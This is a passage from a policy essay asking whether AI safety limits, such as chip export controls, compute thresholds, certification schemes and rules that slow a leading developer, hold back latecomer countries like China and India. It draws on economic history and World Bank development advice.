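Gan's main example gives each country half of what he calls strategic control, its influence over what happens after the contest. In two variations, the agreement holds until month 25.7 if the leader's share is 45 per cent, but only until month 2.9 if it is 60 per cent, because the follower then has little reason to cooperate. A leader that wants a durable agreement thus has a selfish reason to let the follower keep a fair share of influence.

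The other variation supports the leader's caution. In it, the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. The follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. This gives a leader a reason to settle terms before the gap in compute closes, though a follower may see it as another argument for keeping it behind. Gan had no evidence to guide his choice of the values that each country places on survival and control, so the figures in months are illustrative.

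### Whether the aim is security or holding back development

Amodei concedes much of the charge about intent, since he says he wants to slow China's progress. An Anthropic paper that looks ahead to the United States and China in 2028 makes the same point, describing the present task as deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up".

Defenders can accept that the limits are meant to hold China back but dispute the purpose. They want to keep a particular kind of government from gaining decisive military power, which does not require keeping Chinese people poor. Pitt, by contrast, wanted France to buy English manufactures. On this account, Amodei could welcome a rich China so long as it did not lead in frontier AI.

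The distinction is real, but the measures follow it only loosely. The same chip can train a military model or one that reads hospital scans, and an export control aimed at a country also reaches companies with no military ties. Defenders can reply that nobody in Washington can see what a chip in Shenzhen is doing, and that a general-purpose model has military uses whatever its maker intended. That is a strong reply with present technology, but it also means that a limit meant only for security may hold back development in practice. Amodei's case does not rest only on security, since he also assures frontier companies that pacing will protect their commercial advantage.

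Qian doubts that any lead would make American officials comfortable. She thinks much of the fear rests on poor evidence, such as stories of Chinese researchers going home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If officials respond to such stories rather than to the measured gap, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against regulation however large the American lead is.

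Amodei's language may also make his third step harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci calls it unrealistic to describe China as a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. China's official response was hostile, though it had objected to the chip controls for years and would probably have done so again anyway.

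### Who should set the pace, and how strictly

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to set the speed of a race that Anthropic is winning. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would drop them if they got in its way.

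Karpf also criticises the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it. Evaluators at an AI company would work beside people who earn far more, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks they would be less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron before the energy company collapsed.

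Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei already asked governments in the September essay to require evaluators at other companies, and in the November essay he proposes a law and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution. Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence are more persuasive, and they matter abroad because a foreign government that cannot test frontier models would learn little from an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill.

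Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism. He supports the five principles but doubts that they are strong enough to constrain companies. A company could write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed little, and a required test achieves nothing unless someone can act on a bad result. He says that companies have given evaluators some access, but not the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's best safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

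He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so fear of China is a weaker reason for haste. Two other analyses support him. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in compute amounted to a lead of one to two years, so safety rules would have too little effect to decide the race. In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that restrictions on American developers would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because a slower leader gives China less to copy. If so, the United States might be able to slow down without an agreement.

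If that is right, Amodei needs tighter controls on China less than he believes. But both analyses depend on America's large advantage in compute, which existing chip controls help preserve, so they do not show that the United States could safely drop those controls.

Mowshowitz also asks Amodei whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. Only one of Amodei's three reasons against pausing is about authoritarian states. The others are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. If those two reasons would be enough for him even with China in the agreement, then Chinese competition does not explain his refusal to pause.

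### What the argument means for other democracies

Amodei speaks of a lead for democracies, but the companies that hold it are American. His second step gives a role to frontier companies in democratic countries, but India has no frontier companies. Kumari warns that if access to chips, computing power and models comes to depend on alliances, countries like India may have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make.

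The argument gives no reason to hold India back. An Indian frontier developer would add to the democratic side, and India, which has a disputed border with China, has its own reasons to fear a Chinese military lead. A policy that applied the argument consistently would give Indian companies access to the same chips as American ones. The June order on Fable and Mythos departed from this reasoning by treating Indian and British users exactly like Chinese ones.

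Safety and security goals could still diverge for such countries. Someone might smuggle or rent out chips in any new location, and according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Chinese companies already have access to America's best chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. Closing that route would mean checks and some lost business for countries that are not the target. Each new frontier developer would also be another possible source of an accident, whatever its country's form of government.

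Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, sees mixed motives in the call for restraint. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, he accepts that concern for humanity may be genuine but writes that regulation "that raises barriers before latecomers catch up naturally favors incumbents". His criticism is harder to dismiss as Chinese propaganda because he comes from a democracy allied with the United States. Lee hopes that China's own interest in control will open the way to an international safety regime, and he does not conclude that the world should do without limits.

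### The lead without the slowdown

The Trump administration shares Amodei's wish to stay ahead but rejects the rest of his position. Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto counts Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the executives who backed Amodei. The main American resistance therefore came from the White House rather than rival companies.

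The refusal was consistent with earlier policy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* reports that Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety reporting rules soon after taking office, and that his AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance its main goal. Vance warned that Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if they paused for safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

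The administration is also less strict with China than Amodei would like. NDTV reports that it has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing has avoided to develop its own industry. The administration has held back from harsher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctioning companies that distil American models. One reason is that China could again restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

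Sacks and Amodei assume much the same American lead but draw opposite conclusions from it. If every month counts, the United States can never give up a month for safety, so its lead provides no extra time for safety work. The September accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended steps similar to Amodei's first, but the administration has not endorsed a slower pace. The safety argument therefore does little to justify the chip controls as Washington now uses them, which leaves the argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

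Amodei could answer that the controls preserve the option to slow down, because a later government, or this one after a serious accident, could do so only if the lead still existed. This argument is reasonable for someone who expects American policy to change. In the meantime, though, the controls would hold latecomers back, with no promise that the slowdown will come.

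## Which limits hold latecomers back, and which hold leaders back

Chang's version of the charge is about a limit's effect, so it depends on whether the limit widens or narrows the gap between states. A ceiling that applies to everyone narrows the gap, while a control on inputs widens it. An exemption for existing systems can protect a country close behind the leaders but shut out one that has barely started.

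### A worked example

Suppose the leader's best model scores 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a near follower's scores 162 and a late starter's 140. All three improve by 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates the frontier has gained since September 2024. The follower needs four months to gain 5 points and reach the leader's current score, and the late starter needs almost 22 months to gain the 27 points it lacks.

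| Limit | Near follower | Late starter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays 5 points behind, a lag of 4 months | Stays 27 points behind, a lag of 21.6 months |
| Ceiling of 170 for everyone | Draws level after 6.4 months | Draws level after 24 months |
| Everyone's speed halved | Stays 5 points behind, but the lag becomes 8 months | Stays 27 points behind, but the lag becomes 43.2 months |
| Only the leader's speed halved | Draws level after 8 months | Draws level with the leader after 43.2 months |
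| Follower's speed cut to 10 points a year | 10 points behind after a year | No change |
| Ceiling of 155, existing systems exempt | Keeps its 162 and stays 5 points behind | Stops at 155, 12 points behind the leader for good |

The ceiling of 170 stops the leader after 2.4 months, while the late starter can keep improving for two years. By then all three have equally capable systems. None of them can go beyond 170, which is the latecomers' only loss, but the leader has also lost its whole lead.

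Halving everyone's speed treats all three alike, but it doubles the time a latecomer needs to reach any given level. A health ministry waiting for a better diagnostic model would notice the delay, but a defence ministry that compares itself with the leader might not mind, because the gap in points is the same.

If the leader alone slows down, the follower catches up at 172 points and then passes it. Amodei wants input controls to prevent this. A real follower would probably take longer than eight months, since a slower leader gives it less to copy.

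An input control can set a follower back by more than a published estimate of the lag would show. After a year of the control in the example, the leader is at 182 and the follower at 172. At 10 points a year, the follower needs twelve months to reach 182, three times as long as it needed to reach the leader's level before. But the usual estimate measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, so it would show a lag of only eight months.

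The exemption divides the latecomers. The late starter improves for a year and then has to stop, while the leader and the near follower keep systems that were already above the ceiling. China would gain from such a clause, and India would lose. A Chinese diplomat speaking on behalf of all latecomers could therefore accept a limit that an Indian diplomat ought to refuse.

These numbers are illustrative, and a point may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the index. At 15 points a year, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models would take 6.4 months to close, whereas Epoch AI measured a gap of four months. Such differences arise partly because scores jump when companies release new models. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the result depends on whether one compares a follower's model with the leader's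 next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the leader's models. The index also doesn't show where danger begins. Five points near the top might separate a model that can break into a hospital's network from one that cannot, while five points lower down might separate two harmless chatbots.

### Thresholds counted in compute

Regulators have mostly based limits on training compute, as Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, and no legislature has written one in index points. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. An executive order by President Joe Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A developer could exceed either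 threshold by accepting extra duties.

At first such a rule affects only the leaders, because nobody else trains models of that size. But the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, so the rule can eventually apply to latecomers too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a developer whose largest run takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would cross the European threshold in about 20 months and the former American one in 40.

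Whether that is unfair depends on the reason for the rule. If systems become dangerous at a certain level of capability, a latecomer that reaches that level needs the same scrutiny as the leader did. It may need more, because training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP 20 months from now would achieve what takes about six times as much compute today. But if the rule exists because nobody yet understands the newest systems, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and most latecomers would never reach it.

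Thresholds also go out of date because developers have found ways to improve models without larger training runs, such as letting a model use more compute to reason before it answers. Caputo thinks the European rules depend in practice on the leading companies being few and already known to officials, and that many more companies might reach the frontier by these other methods. For a while this would help latecomers, who could advance without triggering any duties. But regulators who noticed might extend the rules to many smaller developers.

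### The cost of compliance

Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that safety rules could entrench the leaders through the cost of testing and audits. His argument is stronger if that cost is fixed, because a fixed cost is a larger share of a smaller budget. If the tests and audits for each new model cost $10 million, whatever its size, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one.

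For a Chinese developer the proportion could look even worse. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of processor time, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The imagined audit would cost nearly twice that, but the comparison exaggerates the burden. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the House science committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's figure covers only the final successful run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before it.

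Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as compute thresholds do, though developers just above the threshold are then the worst placed. Legislators can also set duties in proportion to size. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that each frontier company should devote at least 25 per cent of its compute to published safety research and 70 per cent to customers. The safety share would burden every company equally, but a newcomer with few users would struggle to use 70 per cent of its compute to serve them, and it could not move the unused part into building a better model.

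### Certification tied to market access

Countries face fixed costs too, since each needs a regulator that can inspect AI companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade depend on having such a regulator. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met agreed minimum standards and its officials could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips and models to those countries.

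The plan is modelled on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In its stronger version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. International agreements often fail because no government wants the trouble of punishing a violator. Under this plan, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that developers should need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft forbids training above that threshold, whereas under certification a country's own regulator could allow it. A latecomer that met the standards could therefore build as large a model as anyone else. The leaders would need licences first, because they already train above the threshold.

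The penalty would be less equal than the standard. If Kenya lost its certificate, Kenyan companies would lose foreign customers and perhaps their supply of chips, with little effect on the rest of the world. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to do without American models and chips. Many of them depend on both, so they would look for a reason to overlook the violation. Enforcement could therefore be strict for weak countries and lenient for strong ones, even if nobody intended it. The scheme also doesn't cover AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a state with a large military programme could keep developing AI there.

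The order in which countries join also matters. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that it could begin with just a few major players. Those countries would write the first standards, and others would have to meet them or lose trade. China Daily's comparison with a club would fit this plan too.

Trager and colleagues saw this difficulty. They recommend a board that includes states without frontier AI, but they also discuss giving powerful states more influence to persuade them to take part. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology. Trager and colleagues say that developing countries could join at low cost, especially if the new organisation inspected companies for any state that asked. This would partly meet the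 Rwandan prime minister's complaint about capacity, provided that countries trusted whoever ran the organisation.

### Six ways to slow a leader

Gan studies rules that bind only the leader, and whether a regulator can promise both that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that the leader never falls so far behind schedule that a rival overtakes it. Unlike the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's has no rival. Instead, it limits the leader's delay to 12 months, the catch-up time in the main case of *Agreements Have a Clock*. The limit applies at every level of capability, so a leader that fell 15 months behind and later recovered would still have violated the limit, because a rival could have passed it in between.

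The leader in the model divides its compute between serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. As in the other paper, the full-speed case is 18 months of development with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. At the usual level of effort, each month's work removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger. Nobody has measured that rate. Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of strict risk assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40, and he modelled that regime as a year's pause.

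He then compares six rules. Five of them use up the 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes.

| Rule for the leader | Fall in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | Delay if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 12 months |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 12 months |
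| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 12 months |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 | 25 months |
| Older AI models for AI research | 6.8 | 12 months |
| More safety research, using compute taken from customers | 29.1 | None |

The ceiling on risk is the rule most likely to let a rival overtake the leader. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling would delay the leader by 52 months. The other rules fix how the leader uses its compute, so less productive safety research would leave more danger under those rules without changing the leader's dates.

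A short calculation shows why the ceiling takes so long. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate and not a probability, so it can exceed 1.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower. Each unit of safety knowledge divides the danger by *e*, or about 2.72, so the leader needs ln 57, or about 4.05 units. Even with all its compute in safety research, it gains at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least

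4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

Development may take up to 30 months in total, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research has only a fraction *a* of the assumed productivity, the minimum becomes 17.2 ÷ *a* months. This exceeds 30 once *a* falls below 0.57, and no policy can then keep both promises.

Gan describes a policy that keeps both if *a* is at least 0.69. The leader spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent or less. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, including those in countries that only buy AI. A limit on the leader can therefore harm latecomers without restricting anything they build.

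The last rule in the table bears most directly on the ladder charge. It lowers the danger without delaying the leader, so the leader has no need to slow a follower to compensate. Amodei's reason for holding China back applies only to safety measures that delay the leader, and not all of them do. The gain from this rule ranges from about 7 to 44 points across ten versions of the model with different assumptions. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would do no harm, but the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the use of older models would raise it by 16.8, because both would keep the leader at dangerous levels for longer without making it safer.

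Gan notes that some forecasters and most surveys put the danger far below 75 per cent. A lower figure would not change the productivity needed to keep both promises, provided the ceiling fell in proportion. The model also assumes that the leader obeys the rule and that the danger ends when development is complete.

### Input controls beyond China

For a few months in 2025, the United States planned to ration chips for most of the world. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to Caputo, divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy without limit. Most other countries were capped at 50,000 advanced processors, more than India has reported in its shared pool, unless the buyers met demanding security requirements. China and other adversaries could buy effectively none.

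The rule is the clearest example so far of an input control on latecomers that nobody regarded as rivals. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations began, without replacing it. But the underlying export control laws remained, so Washington needed no new legislation in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable and Mythos from foreigners.

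### Whether chip controls lengthened China's lag

The controls on China have lasted long enough to study, and the best-supported finding is that Chinese developers are short of compute. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that limited access to compute constrains Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

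China's own chips are also expensive. The Asia Society, another American organisation, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC pays an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than Taiwan's TSMC to make chips of the same class. The share of SMIC's chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's, partly because the controls also cover the best chipmaking machines.

It is much harder to show that this shortage made Chinese models fall further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The first controls on AI chips date from October 2022, so this data includes no lag from before the controls for comparison. An average also cannot show whether the gap grew as Washington tightened the rules.

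Critics of the controls rely heavily on DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to the American frontier around the start of 2025. A Brookings commentary argued that the controls may have accelerated China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, also argues that laboratories in adversarial countries are adapting to the constraint instead of being held back by it, though it accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less compute.

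DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems, because it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how the US government first applied the controls. The paper finds some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejects the further claim that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips. Efficient methods also help companies with more chips, and American companies could read DeepSeek's papers.

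Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This shows that they tried hard to replace what they could no longer buy, as one would expect, but not that they succeeded. Chip companies' patents are also weak evidence of how soon a Chinese AI developer can match an American one.

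The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because several things happened at once. Kyle Chan attributes the shortage of compute to the controls and to limited capital, so Chinese start-ups would have had fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Part of the shortage is also China's own choice, because Beijing has avoided the H200. Nobody knows exactly how many restricted chips Chinese companies use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls by themselves give officials no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, whether it has passed through a third country, or whether a restricted company is renting the same computing power online. If smuggling was widespread, a small effect on the lag might mean that restricted chips got through, rather than that chips matter little.

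There is even less evidence about curbs on distillation. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation cuts China's lag roughly in half, stopping it completely would at most double the lag, from six and a half months to 13. Stopping half of it would add about three months. Real curbs would probably achieve less, because developers would look for substitutes. The nine-month lag that Ahmed thought possible in November was also a forecast.

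Chip controls have probably delayed China by some months, though nobody can say how many. People on different sides of the argument have moved towards that view. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that the controls have given the United States a commanding lead in important respects, but that this lead is unlikely to last. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the controls, observes that the debate has shifted from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it. This supports the claim that input controls hold a latecomer back, but counts against calling them a permanent barrier.

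Other latecomers may even have gained. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that tighter limits on computing infrastructure and uncertain access to closed models may have made systems that people can run and adapt themselves more valuable. Chinese companies supplied many of those systems. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. A start-up in Nairobi that downloads such a model may be better off than if Chinese companies had kept their best work closed. It is uncertain how much of this openness is due to the controls, since Chinese companies had other reasons to publish.

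### A test for limits

Four questions help to tell a limit that kicks away the ladder from one that binds the leaders first.

1. Does the leader have to change its plans before anyone else does?
2. Does the limit stop everyone from keeping what it forbids others to build?
3. Could a latecomer that met the same safety standards as the leader get permission to go on?
4. Would the leader suffer as much as a latecomer if it broke the rule?

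American chip controls on China fail on every count, because they never apply to the leader and no safety record would release a Chinese company from them. The Diffusion Rule did slightly better, since most countries could earn more chips by meeting security requirements. Certification does well on the first and third questions, but the leader would probably suffer less than a latecomer for breaking the rules.

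The MIRI draft would immediately stop the leaders' largest projects, but it also favors leaders by exempting existing models and letting only the United States and China veto inspections. Amodei's speed limits would also hold leaders back, but his measures on chips and distillation would mainly restrain latecomers.

A limit that fails the test may still be justified. Keeping terrorists from getting a model that can design a virus is worth doing even if the state that built the model keeps it. But the leader then has to show that the danger is real and that a milder rule would not be enough, and it cannot claim to be sharing the sacrifice.

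Latecomers have historical grounds to doubt that limits will hold leaders back. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways of controlling powerful technologies with military uses. The only multilateral approach they find with a strong precedent is to stop the technology from spreading and agree on rules for its use. That approach let existing nuclear states keep their weapons. The three also find no clear case of major powers restricting their own development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

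## Whether development depends on building frontier AI

The ladder charge depends on the assumption that a country must build frontier AI to become rich or secure. If a country can get most of the benefits by using systems that others build, a limit on building does it little harm, even if the leading states are hypocritical. Critics cite the history of tariffs as support for the assumption, but economists dispute what that history shows, and lessons from cotton or steel may not apply to AI.

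### What the history of tariffs shows

Chang argues that Britain and the United States both developed behind tariffs, contrary to what he calls the "official history of capitalism". In that history, Britain beat interventionist France by trusting free markets, especially after 1846, when it dropped the Corn Laws (its duties on imported grain) and other old protective measures. Chang thinks it clear that the American economy would not have got so far without tariffs, at least in some key infant industries, which are industries that cannot yet compete with established foreign firms but might learn to if the government shelters them for a time.

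In his review of Chang, Irwin objects that Chang shows tariffs and growth coincided but not that one caused the other. The United States started with high literacy, widespread land ownership, secure property and a large internal market, and Irwin thinks it could have grown in spite of its tariffs. He cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that America overtook Britain in income per head largely by raising productivity in services, not manufacturing. Chang also studied only countries that succeeded, and Irwin compares him to a doctor who notices that some long-lived people smoked but doesn't ask how many smokers died young.

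These objections show that Chang has not proved his case, but even a country with every other advantage might still have grown faster because of tariffs. Irwin also objects that nobody really stops developing countries from protecting their industries. He points out that the main trade agreement allows such measures, and that many countries gave them up because the results were disappointing. This objection applies poorly to AI, because governments cannot buy chips that Washington forbids Nvidia to sell them.

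### Better evidence from France and South Korea

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) separates cause from coincidence by comparing regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, when France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Traders got around the blockade by sending goods on longer routes through Germany or southern Europe. This made it much more expensive to bring British yarn to northern France but changed little in the south. The war therefore protected the north more than the south, for reasons that had little to do with how promising each region's cotton industry was.

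French spinners were far behind British spinners. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from a shipping newspaper and counted spindles in handwritten industrial surveys. She then compared a region at the 25th percentile of protection with one at the 75th. She estimates that the better-protected region gained extra spinning capacity about equal to the average region's total at the end of the blockade.

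The industry stayed in the regions where it had grown during the war. Each extra spindle that protection brought a region by 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in regions with more spindles were also more productive 30 years later, and French cotton exports grew relative to Britain's. The effect on income didn't last as long. Protection raised the value that industry produced per head in 1860 but not later, and Juhász's published 2018 version reports the same pattern.

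Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, studied the South Korean government's policy from 1973 to 1979 of favouring steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government supported these industries mainly through subsidised credit, at interest rates about 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Lane compared them with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986, and checked the results against industries in other countries.

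Output in the favoured industries grew by over 100 per cent more than in the others, relative to its level before the drive. Output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. The other industries did not shrink, and Lane found no sign that the drive had crowded out investment in them. The favoured industries were 10 percentage points more likely to gain an advantage in world markets, though some of these benefits appeared only after the policy ended. Foreign lenders had expected much less. In 1969 the World Bank helped block an early Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

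The two studies support List more than a reader of Irwin's review might expect. Temporary shelter or support can create a lasting industry where it would otherwise have stayed small. But both studies compare one region or industry with another, so they can't show how much richer the whole country became, or whether Korea's cheap loans would have done more good elsewhere. Juhász says her evidence is not by itself a case for protection in similar settings. In an article by the American Economic Association (2017), she warned against applying it to the present, because multinational companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily.

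That warning fits AI only partly, because the leading state restricts the movement of the best chips and chipmaking machines. Britain similarly banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French obtained blueprints and hired some English and Irish engineers, but most still lacked the practical knowledge that comes from running the machines. The ban slowed French spinners, and the blockade then sheltered them while they learned. American chip controls may have both effects on China, since they deprive its AI developers of chips and keep Nvidia from competing with its chipmakers.

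Mechanised spinning was the most advanced industry of its day, but it was cheap to enter. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, whereas the leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on training and data centres. South Korea's planners wanted modern weapons but chose steel and machinery first, because the country could not yet make advanced arms at scale. A latecomer in AI that followed the Korean example would begin with chip assembly, data centres or modest models, and leave frontier models for later.

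### The case that using AI is enough

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the fullest case for leaving frontier AI to others. The Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and then build their own frontier models only if they can afford to. It argues that the countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers were those with the infrastructure, skills and institutions to use them, and not always those that invented them.

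Few countries could afford to build frontier AI. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Building a frontier model costs less than that, because much of the equipment will be used to serve customers, but even a small part of the sum would be too much for most governments.

Some useful AI systems cost very little. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year's worth of learning, for about $5 each. Researchers published that result in 2024, so Rori was using technology well behind today's frontier. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560.

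The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could help people do their work in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer group, and Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026) puts that share at 18.7 per cent in rich countries. Poorer countries thus have a much smaller share of jobs that AI could automate, but almost as large a share in which it could help workers. These percentages describe what AI could do and don't predict how many people will lose work.

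Developing countries could still lose jobs to AI before they benefit from it. A study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, reported in Dawn, found that workers in jobs exposed to automation are often already online, while many workers whom AI could help lack reliable internet access. One large freelance platform said that the jobs it outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, although the World Bank calls the wider evidence on outsourcing mixed. Building a frontier model would not bring those jobs back and could at most give a country another source of income.

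The Bank's growth estimates are less encouraging than its advice, because they imply that AI could slow poorer countries' catch-up even while raising their growth. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. At the rates without AI, developing economies' output relative to that of advanced economies would double in about 25 years. At the rates with it, doubling would take about 56 years. Nobody expects these rates to last that long, but the calculation illustrates how much the catch-up could slow.

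The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider adoption of AI in advanced economies. In April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. A third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024. Limits on frontier AI did not cause these gaps in adoption and electricity supply.

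The Bank admits that firm evidence of large-scale benefits is hard to find. It reports that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The case for using AI rests more on promising trials and the history of earlier technologies than on proof that AI has already made a poor country richer.

A follower of List might distrust this advice because it comes from the World Bank, which doubted Korean steel before Korea went on to succeed in heavy industry. This time, however, the Bank's advice leaves room for latecomers to build. It cites Malaysia, which spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips before a Malaysian company launched a locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. This progression is close to what List recommended, and a limit that stopped countries from taking the later steps would conflict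 with both his advice and the Bank's.

Grigorian (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from public finances in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a commentary for the Center for Global Development. Many developing countries are deep in debt, and their governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Grigorian would rather they improve governance and help businesses use AI. His argument is about what these countries can afford, so it leaves open whether they would gain from an AI industry if someone else paid for part of it.

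### India's reason for not pausing

Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that India's IT ministry sees no reason to pause AI research, since the country is not at the frontier. The ministry says much of India's work is on applications and models for domestic needs. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also see wider adoption, and managing its consequences, as India's more immediate concern.

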